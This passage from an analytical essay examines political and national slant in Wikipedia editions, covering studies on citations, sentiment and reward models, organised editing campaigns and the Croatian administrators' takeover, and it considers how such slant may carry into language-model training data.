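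Training on the editors' opening teaches the model to predict "genocide" after "The Gaza", and then a definition. "Genocide" is part of the grammatical subject, like "photosynthesis" in "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants make sugar", so the sentence presupposes that there is a genocide and goes on to describe it. Training on Wales's opening would teach the model to predict "genocide" as a label that some bodies apply and others reject. The model would not get the talk page in either case, or any hint that the other version had been seriously proposed.

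The date of the snapshot also affects which version of the article a model is trained on. Olmo 3's encyclopedia text dates from March 2023, before the war, so the article could have entered its training data only through web pages. A snapshot from January 2024 would have "Allegations" in the article's title. One from the first days of November 2025 would contain the text that happened to be live when the administrator locked the page.

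How much any of this changes a chatbot's answers is a separate question. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) warned that once something is on Wikipedia, "it can become an established fact", because chatbots take so much of their information from the site. That is plausible when a chatbot looks up the article while answering, but less plausible when a model is trained on the article along with a vast amount of other news and comment about the war.

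### The same history in different languages

Editors who disagree about Gaza in English have to argue on the same talk page. When the two sides write in different languages, they may never meet, and each edition can settle the dispute by itself.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examined three events in Romanian history that neighbouring countries remember differently. One is the Battle of Posada in 1330, between Hungary and Wallachia, a principality in what is now Romania. The researchers extracted all 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the battle as they stood in February 2026. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview each citation with the surrounding text and asked whether the article used the source to support a Romanian story of heroic defence, a Hungarian story of a treacherous trap, or neither. Two human annotators labelled a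 large part of the citations without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with it well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.75 and 0.85).

| Edition | Citations | Pro-Romanian | Pro-Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 45 | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 52 | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 22 | 31.8% | 0% |

Only 2 of the 119 sources appeared in more than one edition. Creanga and colleagues call this citation isolation, and acknowledge that language explains part of it, since Romanian editors read Romanian historians. They also had no uncontested subject for comparison, so articles about a river, say, might share equally few sources. The difference in stance is harder to explain by language, because the Hungarian editors also worked mostly from their own country's literature and ended up with a balanced list. However, the study covers only one battle, and the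 annotators were also native speakers whose own national histories may have influenced their judgments.

The Romanian article could fully follow Wikipedia's rule on tone and still be lopsided, because the slant comes from which historians it relies on. On the website, a careful reader can notice that nearly all the footnotes support one side. Extracting the text for training removes the footnotes, which are the easiest way to detect the slant.

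For the other two events, the researchers had a language model score 29 versions of the articles, from 2005 to 2024, for how far they favoured the Romanian side. The Romanian article on Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, fell from 76 out of 100 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article had scored between 30 and 65, then rose to 72 in 2024, when it also mentioned Soviet deportations, which earlier versions had rarely done. Creanga and colleagues suggest that Russian editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but say that this needs more research.

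These scores are less reliable than the citation counts. They partly reflect how confident the model was that an article took a side, which is different from how strongly it did. The comparison is also uneven because the Romanian article covers the region while the Russian one covers its annexation. If the jump is real, though, two models trained on Russian snapshots a few years apart learned noticeably different accounts of 1940.

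A multilingual model trains on all these editions together. It might answer a question in Romanian with the Romanian edition's account and a question in Turkish with the Turkish edition's. It might also merge the accounts, or favour the one in whichever language supplied the most text. Creanga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' answers often matched the geopolitical position associated with the dominant language in their training data.

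Their own experiment tested an easier task, asking a model to combine conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles on the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler raided an Ottoman camp. The attack is a victory in the Romanian article and a failed assassination in the Turkish one. When the prompt asked only for a summary, the model often presented one side's version as settled, and its output scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. Asking for a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides raised the score to 0.95. Asking the model to report each source's claims without resolving the dispute raised the score to 1.00.

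The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because another language model graded the answers and rewarded what the prompt had requested. The low score is more useful, since most people would type a plain request for a summary. Even when given both accounts, the model tended to produce a consensus that didn't exist. The task would have been harder in pretraining, with the Romanian and Turkish articles far apart among trillions of other tokens and no instruction to compare them.

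## Does Wikipedia lean politically, and by what standard?

The editors of "Gaza genocide" were fighting over single sentences, but many critics complain that English Wikipedia as a whole leans left. Researchers have tested this by counting politically loaded phrases, checking which news outlets editors cite, and scoring how favourably articles treat politicians. All three methods show a modest lean to the left, mostly on American politics. None of them can separate what editors added from what was already in their sources or in the events themselves.

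### Wikipedia against Britannica

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) is the oldest and most careful comparison. It paired Wikipedia articles with articles from the online *Encyclopædia Britannica* on 3,918 subjects in American politics that both covered, using the text as it stood on one day in June 2012. Pairing the articles controls for the fact that some subjects attract one party's vocabulary wherever people write about them.

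They measured slant with 1,000 phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other. For instance, Republicans favour "death tax", while Democrats favour "estate tax". An article's slant is negative if it leans towards Democratic phrases and positive if it leans towards Republican ones. Its bias is the absolute value of its slant, so two articles that lean equally far in opposite directions have an average slant of zero but are both biased.

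Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic, and Wikipedia leaned further. The difference in slant was insignificant in 19 of 23 topic categories. In the other four, Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

Length explains a good part of the gap. The Wikipedia articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, and a longer article has more room for code phrases. With length held constant, Wikipedia was still more Democratic by about 0.01 on the paper's scale, roughly what doubling an article's length adds. Per word, Wikipedia was very slightly closer to neutral than Britannica.

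The per-word figure is probably more relevant to a language model. What a model learns about "estate tax" and "death tax" depends on how often each phrase appears in similar contexts, and a long article contains a lot of text besides its code phrases.

Heavily revised articles were less biased. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a drop in bias of about 0.01, and doubling the length with a rise of about 0.02. At those rates, an article that doubled in length would need four times as many revisions to keep the same level of bias. These figures compare different articles at one moment, so they don't prove that revision reduced the bias. The average article had 1,924 revisions, which Greenstein and Zhu considered too few to erase its bias.

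The method can count ordinary vocabulary as partisan. "Estate tax" is the legal name of the tax, so an encyclopedia would use it whatever its editors' politics. Some code phrases, such as "Saddam Hussein", have no equivalent that the other party prefers. Greenstein and Zhu had a copy editor pick out the 638 phrases that do have substitutes, and the results held with those alone. Coverage is a bigger limitation. Johnson and colleagues point out that in related work by Greenstein and Zhu, 60% of Wikipedia's articles on American politics matched none of the phrases. The articles also date from 2012, and both Wikipedia and the parties' vocabulary have changed since.

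### The outlets that editors cite

Yang and Colavizza (2024), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, worked with 29.3 million citations from English Wikipedia as of May 2020. They took each outlet's leaning from its audience on Facebook, which sorts people into five groups from very liberal (−2) to very conservative (+2). Suppose 20% of an outlet's audience is very liberal, 40% liberal, 25% moderate, 10% conservative and 5% very conservative. Its score is then

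$$0.20(-2)+0.40(-1)+0.25(0)+0.10(1)+0.05(2)=-0.6.$$

The average citation scored −0.51, about halfway between moderate and liberal. The lean appeared in all the broad subject areas, including science.

Yang and Colavizza could score only 16.6% of the citations, which Johnson and colleagues warn is a small and unrepresentative fraction of the sources in use. Most citations are to sources other than news, though, and the scored ones amount to roughly half of the estimated 8.9 million news citations. The −0.51 figure therefore covers only some of the news that editors cite, and it is a poor guide to articles that rely on books and journals.

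The score also describes an outlet's audience rather than its content. A football report in *The Guardian* counts as much as one of its opinion columns. There is also no baseline, so if the news that editors can find and read online averages −0.5, editors who picked articles at random would get the same result. A count of citations therefore mixes the bias of the media with the bias that editors add when they choose among outlets. Johnson and colleagues want researchers to separate the two because they call for different remedies.

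Wikipedia's editors may favor outlets with liberal audiences only because those outlets are more reliable. Yang and Colavizza tested this with reliability ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Compared with outlets rated "mostly factual", those rated "high" had somewhat more liberal audiences (by 0.09), but those rated "very high" had more conservative ones (by 0.16), and those rated "mixed" had the most liberal audiences of all. Reliability as this website rates it therefore doesn't explain the lean, but editors judge reliability for themselves and may disagree with its ratings.

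Their rules treat bias and reliability as separate things. A government's press release is biased, but it is a reliable source for what the government's position is. Reliability also depends on the use, as some of the verdicts that Johnson and colleagues list make clear:

- Editors accept HuffPost except on politics.
- They accept *Forbes* when its own staff wrote the piece, but not its outside contributors.
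- They accept the technology site CNET only for articles from before October 2020.
- They generally reject posts on X, unless people are describing themselves.

English Wikipedia collects such verdicts in a list of "perennial sources", or sources that editors keep arguing about. Johnson and colleagues describe the list as a summary of current consensus that leaves room for exceptions. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, regards it as a blacklist. In Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, he calls it ideologically one-sided and complains that editors treat it as strict policy although it has no official standing. Research that Johnson and colleagues review found that only 23% of English articles cite anything on the list, so its direct reach is limited. It probably matters much more on political subjects, where the arguments about sources occur.

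### Rozado's sentiment scores

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), David Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, examined the tone in which Wikipedia uses politically charged terms. Rozado compiled 1,628 such terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, and collected up to 200 paragraphs mentioning each from an October 2022 snapshot of the encyclopedia. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each paragraph's use of the term as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1).

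Left-leaning names had higher average sentiment than right-leaning names among recent American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and among Western prime ministers. Rozado found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks. These exceptions are evidence against a general hostility to the right, although Rozado suggests that American politics may be more polarised and that British politicians may share names with other people.

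The averages don't separate how editors write from the events they describe. Suppose a senator goes to prison for taking bribes. A neutral sentence about the conviction will probably score −1, and if one party had more such senators, its average would fall even if editors wrote about both parties neutrally. A sentence that accurately reports criticism of a senator has the same effect. Rozado told the model to label how the text used the name, which should stop it from counting a politician's own angry speeches, but bad news and other people's criticism can still lower the score. This is why Johnson and colleagues distrust sentiment scores unless the texts are closely matched.

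They also advise caution about using language models to judge Wikipedia, because the models were trained on it. If GPT-3.5 had learned from Wikipedia to associate a name with scandal, it might read scandal into a neutral paragraph about that person, and the result would partly reflect the slant it was supposed to test for.

The lean in citations could produce some of the lean in tone. Johnson and colleagues note that partisan bias in American news often appears as negative coverage of the other party, so editors who rely on outlets with liberal audiences may find more negative material about Republicans. But they also cite evidence that editors are quick to tone down negative coverage of politicians. Nobody has measured the net effect.

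### From Wikipedia to OpenAI's embeddings

Rozado then looked for the same associations in OpenAI's technology. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, or vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rozado trained embeddings on Wikipedia alone, using an older method called word2vec, and measured how close the political names were to 878 positive and 878 negative words. Left-leaning names were typically closer to the positive words. Rozado repeated the measurement with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and compared the two sets of associations.

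The report describes the correlation as "mild-to-moderate". In City Journal, the institute's magazine, Rozado called it only "a slight similarity in political bias".

Even a strong correlation would not show that OpenAI's model got these associations from Wikipedia. Newspapers, books and social media presumably contain many of them too. Rozado rules out influence in the other direction because the Wikipedia text came from 2022. He concedes that something else could have shaped both, but still considers influence from Wikipedia the most likely explanation. The comparison gives little support for that. A better test would be to train a third set of embeddings on newspapers. If those matched OpenAI's just as well, there would be no reason to single out Wikipedia.

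OpenAI sells text-embedding-3-large as a separate model from ChatGPT, for tasks such as search, so a slant in it need not appear in a chatbot's answers.

### Three standards for one article

Even if the measurements are right and English Wikipedia leans mildly left on American politics, an editor who believes in due weight could deny that this shows bias, provided that reliable sources lean just as far. Whether the lean is a fault depends on what neutrality requires. Wikipedia's article "Yahweh" is a good test because three different standards of neutrality would produce three different pages.

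In 2025, Wikipedia's article on Yahweh introduced him in the past tense, as "an ancient Semitic deity of weather and war" who had headed the pantheon of a polytheistic religion. Yahweh is also the name of the God Jews and Christians worship today. On the talk page, one editor explained that the article was about ancient history and pointed to separate articles called "God in Judaism" and "God in Christianity".

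The due weight rule supports most of this. What people in the Levant worshipped three thousand years ago is a historical question, and scholars who study inscriptions and compare ancient texts have evidence about it that faith alone doesn't provide. The rule also gives editors of different faiths a literature they can check together. Britta Gustafson argues in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* that the rule improves articles, because a dispute sends editors looking for better sources.

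Somebody has to decide in advance which sources count, and Sanger objects in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that worldviews disagree about this. Secular Bible scholarship excludes supernatural explanations as a matter of method, so an article that relies on it will never treat Yahweh as a living God, however fairly it summarises the literature. This objection is stronger against the article's scope than against its historical claims. No finding about the Iron Age requires Wikipedia to give the plain title "Yahweh" to the ancient deity and put the God of present-day worshippers under another name.

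**Equal room for viewpoints** is the standard Sanger wants restored. In a January 2002 policy draft, he wrote that an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". An opening written to this standard might say that Yahweh is the name of God in the Hebrew Bible, that Jews and Christians worship him as the only God, and that many historians believe the early Israelites worshipped him alongside others. A rabbi and an atheist historian could both accept that opening, and a reader couldn't tell which of them had written it. The main attraction of this approach is that editors don't have to decide which view is correct.

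But equal room still needs a limit, as Sanger admits, because "there are many cranks in the world". Sanger's outline of a strictly neutral article would include any view that is significant in a major tradition or population, and would represent minority views in proportion, so the room isn't quite equal. It gives weight to followers and traditions, whereas Wikipedia gives weight to sources. The number of people who hold a belief shows how widespread it is, but is poor evidence about what happened in the Iron Age. Under Sanger's standard, an article on human evolution might also have to leave open whether humans evolved.

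Presenting several perspectives side by side would avoid the need for a single answer. In *Enable competing articles*, Sanger proposes that Wikipedia allow more than one article on a subject, each with a declared framework covering its audience and tradition, the sources allowed, and the range of opinion treated as respectable. "Yahweh" could have a historians' version, a Catholic version and a Reformed Protestant one. The framework would appear at the top of each article, so nobody would have to present their own assumptions as everybody's.

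Tim Shell, a business partner of Jimmy Wales, suggested competing articles on the same topic for Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor. Sanger opposed the idea because there were too few volunteers to write everything twice. Wikipedia no longer has that shortage, but other objections remain. The Wikipedia Flood (2025), a blog itself hostile to Wikipedia, argues that the same editors could write the competing articles just as badly.

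A more serious problem is that Sanger's plan lets whoever starts an article choose who may edit it. Opponents would no longer have to argue with each other, and those arguments do much to moderate slanted pages. The Romanian and Hungarian articles on the Battle of Posada, which shared hardly any sources, give some idea of the result. Sanger's list of possible frameworks includes a "modern Chinese" one that draws on official state publications, so a government's position would have its own approved page.

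If developers stripped out the label along with the banners and footnotes, a language model would train on several confidently stated but incompatible accounts of Yahweh, with nothing to show which tradition each came from. Under the equal-room standard, the attributions are inside the sentences, so they would remain in the training text.

### Sanger's ban

In 2026 Sanger tried to pursue these ideas within Wikipedia by starting a WikiProject, a group of volunteers who work together on part of the site. While editors were debating whether to recognise "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", he linked to the discussion in a post to about 91,000 followers on X, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Wikipedia's canvassing rules discourage editors from selectively inviting people who will take their side.

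On 22 June, an administrator closed the resulting discussion with a "clear consensus" to ban Sanger from editing. According to the reasons reproduced in *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), participants agreed that he had canvassed and was not there to build an encyclopedia, and many worried that he was calling for "outing", or exposing the real identities of pseudonymous editors. Milder sanctions, such as a ban from certain topics, had significant support but no consensus.

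Ban discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but an administrator imposed Sanger's ban early. A second administrator reinstated it after about ten hours, once the 72 hours had passed. Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges or separate judge. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, told 404 Media that it was an open community discussion, which Sanger had tried to recast as a trial, and that Sanger had ignored a warning about similar behaviour two months earlier. Some editors thought the penalty excessive. In the comments below the article by Bri and colleagues, user Randy Kryn argued that a reprimand and a short ban would have been enough, and that people were punishing Sanger for what they feared might happen next. Another editor replied that governments have jailed editors whose identities became known.

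Gustafson stresses that proposing the project was not an offence. The ban is weak evidence that Wikipedia expels people for conservative opinions, since administrators routinely block other editors for canvassing. It is harder to say whether they would have been as strict with somebody they agreed with. Rozado cites earlier research that found Wikipedia's arbitrators favoured left-of-centre views when enforcing its rules, but a single case involving this much provocation can't settle the question.

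### Is a truthful model a neutral one?

Due weight rests on the hope that an encyclopedia that follows reliable sources will also be fair. Developers who train models to be truthful could easily hope that a model that prefers true statements will also be politically neutral. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this second hope in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*.

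They worked with reward models, which score pieces of text and which developers use in post-training to steer a chatbot towards higher-scoring answers. A reward model usually learns from pairs. If it gives a true statement the score $r_T$ and a false one $r_F$, training reduces

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_T-r_F)}},$$

which gets smaller as the true statement pulls ahead. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 2 gives 0.13. Nothing in the formula refers to politics.

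Fulay and colleagues turned base models of three sizes into reward models by training them on four sets of true and false statements. One set, FEVER, consists of claims about people and things extracted from Wikipedia. The others are school-style science questions, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and simple facts that other language models wrote. The researchers removed the explicitly political items they found, then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning.

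Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on labour unions, but conservative statements scored higher on the death penalty and taxation.

Political content remaining in the training data is an unlikely cause of the lean, since there was very little to begin with. Style could be another cause, for instance if both false statements and right-leaning ones used more negations. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other datasets, so style may explain the lean in that case but probably not in the others.

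Fulay discussed two further explanations in *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM. One is that even carefully curated collections of facts may not be fully objective. The other is that the base models may already have linked truth with left-leaning positions during pretraining, and training on facts then strengthened the link. The second explanation would fit the finding that larger models lean more, since they pick up more from pretraining, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

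Another possibility is that some of the left-leaning statements were better supported. One pair contrasts the claim that clean energy will create jobs with the claim that subsidies for it distort the market, and both are partly empirical. If the evidence favours the left-leaning side more often across the pairs, a model that had learned to recognise truth should lean left. This explanation is more plausible for climate than for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. GPT-3.5, which wrote all the political statements, may also have made the left-leaning ones sound more like textbook facts.

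The experiment doesn't isolate Wikipedia as a cause. Of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, 11 leaned left, so every dataset, including those that didn't come from Wikipedia, produced a left lean in at least two of the three model sizes. The Pythia base models had also all been pretrained on the Pile, which contains Wikipedia and many other sources, so Wikipedia's influence can't be separated at that stage either.

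## How have organised groups changed what encyclopedias say?

Thousands of editors who never coordinate could produce English Wikipedia's mild political lean just by citing the outlets they read. But some groups have set out to change what an encyclopedia says, and how long their text survives varies widely.

| Kind of change | Who makes it | How it comes to light | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
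| Vandalism | anyone, often for fun | other editors or software notice it | usually minutes or hours |
| Covert paid editing | people working for the article's subject | suspicious edit histories, leaked messages | until somebody looks closely |
| Coordinated advocacy | committed volunteers with a shared cause | edit histories, leaked chats, complaints to arbitrators | often years, if it keeps to the rules |
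| Governance capture | an edition's own administrators | complaints from editors they have blocked, press reports | as long as they hold power |
| State-friendly copy | founders and staff who follow a government's line | the founders announce it | as long as the site runs |

### Ten minutes or three years

Suppose Wikimedia takes a snapshot every 15 days. A vandal replaces the supermarket's history with an insult, and another editor reverts it ten minutes later. There are 21,600 minutes in 15 days, so the chance that the insult is live when a snapshot is taken is 10/21,600, or about 0.05%. For text that stands for *d* days, the chance is

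$$p=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{15}\right).$$

Text that stands for three days has a 20% chance of being in a snapshot, and text that stands for 15 days or more is certain to be in at least one. Text that stands for three years is in about 73 snapshots.

The vandal's odds are even worse if a developer trains on only one snapshot from that year. The ten minutes then have to coincide with that particular snapshot, which is a chance of about 1 in 53,000. Text that stood all year will be in whichever snapshot the developer picks. (Somebody who knew the schedule could time an edit to it and beat these odds.)

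Vandalism is so common that every snapshot still contains some. The title of Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. If vandals made 100,000 edits between two snapshots and each lasted ten minutes, about 46 would be in the second snapshot. But they would be scattered over unrelated pages and wouldn't favour any common view, so a model would have little to learn from them. Hoaxes are more dangerous because they look like real articles, but editors deal with many of them quickly too, according to earlier research cited in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025).

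Slant therefore matters more for training than vandalism when the slanted text follows the encyclopedia's rules, or when the people who could remove it want to keep it.

### Paying for a better article

Wikimedia's terms of use allow paid editing if the editor discloses it. Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, secretly paid for help with his Wikipedia article. The Signpost (2026) quotes a message in which he complained that nobody had mentioned "a 10k fee per month" and that the estimate had started at 20 and then gone up by 10 twice.

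Editors later undid the changes. The Times called the hired editors' work "hacking", which puzzled The Signpost's writers because anyone may edit a public page. They guessed that the newspaper had taken the word from the hired editors' marketing.

An edit history records what an account changed but not who paid for it, so proof of payment had to come from outside Wikipedia. The Signpost published its full account of the edits in December 2025, six years after Epstein's death in 2019. Other payments may never be discovered if nobody leaks them.

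States can influence Wikimedia's sites openly. Spider's Web's *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* (2026) reports a warning from Marcin Żabiński, who sits on a Polish government council on foreign disinformation. Żabiński searched for Crimea on Wikimedia Commons, the library of free images and recordings that Wikipedia draws on, and found that many of the results came from Russian official or pro-Russian sources, including scenes of rallies in favour of annexation and of politicians signing documents. Such files can be genuine and correctly licensed and still give a one-sided picture if Russia uploads far more than Ukraine. The article doesn't give a count. A model trained only on text would get the captions but not the pictures.

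### The ADL's 30 editors

Coordinated advocacy is difficult to prove, because people who share a view will edit the same pages and support each other without any plan. Wikipedia allows this and encourages them to argue their case openly on talk pages, but it forbids them to arrange changes in private. Campaigners on many subjects, including the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, edit Wikipedia, but the fiercest accusations of coordination concern Israel.

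The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, published its main investigation, *Editing for Hate*, in March 2025. Its researchers looked at how quickly editors followed one another on pages about Israel, Jews or Palestinians, and picked out 30 who seemed to work closely together, whom the ADL calls "bad-faith editors". They compared them with three other groups of 30: the most active editors of the article on the Israel–Hamas war, the most active on relations between China and the United States, and editors chosen at random from Wikipedia's 5,000 busiest.

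| | The ADL's 30 | War article | China–US article | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages mentioning another member, past year | 1,012 | 234 | 36 | 6 |
| Edits within an hour of another member's on the same page, past ten years | 71,855 | 45,925 | 4,961 | 486 |
| The same, past year | 19,605 | 16,063 | 815 | 42 |
| Agreement in votes on keeping or deleting articles | 90% | 68% | – | – |

The timing figures are weak evidence of coordination, because the researchers used timing to choose the 30. Even with that selection, the 30 were only 22% ahead of the war article's editors, whom the ADL considers genuine, in the most recent year. The messages and votes are more informative, but like-minded people who have worked on one narrow subject for a decade would probably also mention each other often and vote alike.

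The comparison also needed a group of equally active editors sympathetic to Israel, chosen in the same way. If they had shown the same pattern, that would suggest entrenched editors behave this way on any side. The ADL guessed from editing sessions of up to eight hours that some of the 30 might be paid, but it acknowledged that it couldn't know their circumstances.

The edits themselves are easier to judge. In October 2023 an editor moved the sentence about governments that designate Hamas a terrorist group from the start of the article's second paragraph to near the end of the fourth. The fact stayed on the page but became less prominent, so this is a matter of framing and due weight. One of the 30 editors also deleted citations to several peer-reviewed articles from "Palestinian political violence". That deletion is harder to defend, unless there is a good reason for it on the talk page.

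The ADL's clearest examples come from the Arabic edition. The Arabic article on Hamas used the first person plural to describe the movement's women ("We find them as mothers") and praised them for raising children to love jihad. This breaks the rule on tone, whether or not its editors coordinated.

### Bans that leave the text in place

Shortly before the ADL's report, English Wikipedia's arbitrators, 15 elected volunteers who rule on editors' conduct, banned eight editors "from both sides" of the conflict, according to The Forward. The ADL said that six of the 30 editors in its report received topic bans, which bar an editor from one subject only. It also said that Tech for Palestine, an advocacy group, had apparently recruited volunteers to edit systematically until the arbitrators banned one leading editor from the whole site. That ban is better evidence of organised editing than the ADL's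 statistics, because the arbitrators had examined an individual case.

The Wikimedia Foundation has long taken a hands-off approach to content. Jewish Insider (2025) reported that the foundation had been unresponsive when Jewish advocates raised concerns before the ADL's report came out. A scholar whose research the ADL had cited wrote in The Forward that the ADL had misinterpreted it. Her former co-author then wrote to the same newspaper defending the report's accuracy.

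The ADL also had its own dispute with the editors. In June 2024 they had rated it "generally unreliable" as a source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, although CJR, an American magazine about journalism, stresses that the rating varies by subject. Jewish groups asked the Foundation to overrule the editors and it declined, according to The Forward's *Wikipedia’s operator rejects Jewish groups’ call to override editors on ADL trustworthiness*. The dispute is a reason to check how the ADL interprets its counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

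In October 2026 the ADL published a follow-up, *Damage Done*. Coordinated activity had fallen by about 95%, according to the summary in Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), and sanctions totalled six topic bans and three site bans. But nobody had systematically reviewed what the banned editors had written. On six prominent articles, including "Hamas" and "Zionism", 91% of one banned editor's work was still live.

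The ADL now counted 19 active accounts, eight from the original group and 11 new. Their methods were subtler and easier to defend under Wikipedia's rules. They hedged factual claims, reverted other people's changes, and rebuilt articles slowly. On pages about sexual violence during the attacks of 7 October 2023, editors had made at least 89 reverts to defend a sceptical framing.

In November 2023, an editor made the largest single change in the follow-up, cutting about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war. The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* reports that the cut included forensic documentation of atrocities on 7 October, and that the article now mentions them only briefly, as reported claims. If so, the article gives readers and models much less detail about the atrocities and expresses doubt about them.

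Some of the other figures sound worse than they are. The 91% has no baseline. Most of what any experienced editor writes may survive, and much of it may be dates and punctuation. The 11 new accounts had also made the latest edit on about six in ten of the 229 articles that at least two of the 19 had edited. Israel National News equates the latest edit with the page's current text, but the latest edit may only have corrected a comma.

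The text outlasted the bans because the arbitrators punish conduct and leave content to the other editors. A banned editor's sentences stay until somebody argues for changing them, and sometimes the rules postpone that argument. The introduction to "Zionism" stated that Zionists wanted a state with "as much land, as many Jews, and as few Palestinian Arabs as possible". In February 2025, an uninvolved administrator stopped discussion of that sentence for 12 months. The Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Et tu, Wikipedia?* notes that in December 2025 editors froze the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre" until at least August 2026.

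The dispute over whether the sentence about Zionism is slanted or reflects the scholarship is the usual argument about due weight. Snapshots are taken every 15 days, so a sentence that stays up for a year appears in 24 of them, whether or not it is slanted.

The ADL wants the Foundation to verify the identity of anyone who edits sensitive subjects. That would make hidden coordination harder, but would expose volunteers to governments that jail editors. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) accuses the ADL and its allies of exposing and intimidating editors, and describes two decades of attacks on Wikipedia by the pro-Israel side. Both organisations are now campaigning over what AI learns from Wikipedia, though the ADL's 2025 findings cover Wikipedia's pages, not chatbots' answers.

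### How administrators took over the Croatian Wikipedia

Editors who disagree about Israel on English Wikipedia can still argue with each other, but on the Croatian edition, a small group of administrators with far-right views got rid of most of their opponents between about 2011 and 2020. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs how the administrators did this from public records and 15 interviews, mostly with people who had edited the Croatian or Serbian Wikipedia.

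The Croatian Wikipedia started in 2003. Its founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. One of them, whom an interviewee described as wanting to "rule Wikipedia", was for a while practically the only active bureaucrat, a user who can appoint administrators. Anyone who wanted a position therefore needed this person's favour.

Another administrator built up a personal following and moved decisions to private chats on Discord and Telegram. He installed friends as administrators and made two of them checkusers, who can see technical data about accounts to help them catch sockpuppets (extra accounts that someone runs under false identities). The group itself used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections, and one of its checkusers eventually fabricated data to try to clear himself.

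The edition had no written policy on when administrators could block people, and its page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one. The group blocked its critics freely. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor added material on gay rights, and administrators repeatedly deleted it over small points of language or style. Many people stopped editing.

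The best-known result was the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that the Ustaše ran during the Second World War. The Ustaše were the Croatian fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state and murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp". From 2017 to 2020 the Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp", and gave known deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates. Smallbones explains in *Croatian Wikipedia*, a report for The Signpost, that the administrators also played down the convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s.

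Jasenovac is a clearer case than "Gaza genocide" or "Zionism", because the due weight policy rules out giving deniers equal space and the Croatian edition's own administrators enforced it anyway. Every Croatian snapshot from those three years would have contained this violation. The web also has much less Croatian text than English, so a model's training data would have included fewer Croatian pages that contradicted the deniers.

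### How control was regained

Editors had complained about the Croatian edition since about 2007, and journalists had written about it since 2010, but neither achieved much for a decade. Volunteers opened several requests for comment on Meta-Wiki, where people from all the editions discuss common problems. In 2018 the news site Balkan Insight published an article headlined "How Croatian Wikipedia Made a Concentration Camp Disappear". By 2020 volunteers had got many of the administrators removed. That November, a request for comment ended with the leader, who used the name Kubura, being banned from all of Wikimedia's sites. One participant said that Kubura had "an army of socks", meaning extra accounts run by the same person.

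The Foundation acted late, and was still planning an inquiry when volunteers were already discussing Kubura's ban. It published an outside expert's report in June 2021. The expert recommended that Croatian editors rebuild their rules, choose administrators jointly with the related editions, and consider merging back into the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia, from which the Croatian edition had split. The expert also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

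Editors have been rewriting the articles since then, and one of them told Kharazian and colleagues that it was now possible to work there. But repairing the encyclopedia has taken longer than removing the people. In October 2022 the blocking policy was still a proposal, and a new administrator said that fighting vandalism left little time for writing rules.

### Why the Serbian edition escaped

The Serbian Wikipedia started in the same month, in a closely related language, and was an equally attractive target for nationalists. Both editions had readers on about 4 million devices a month. Kharazian and colleagues think two differences protected the Serbian one.

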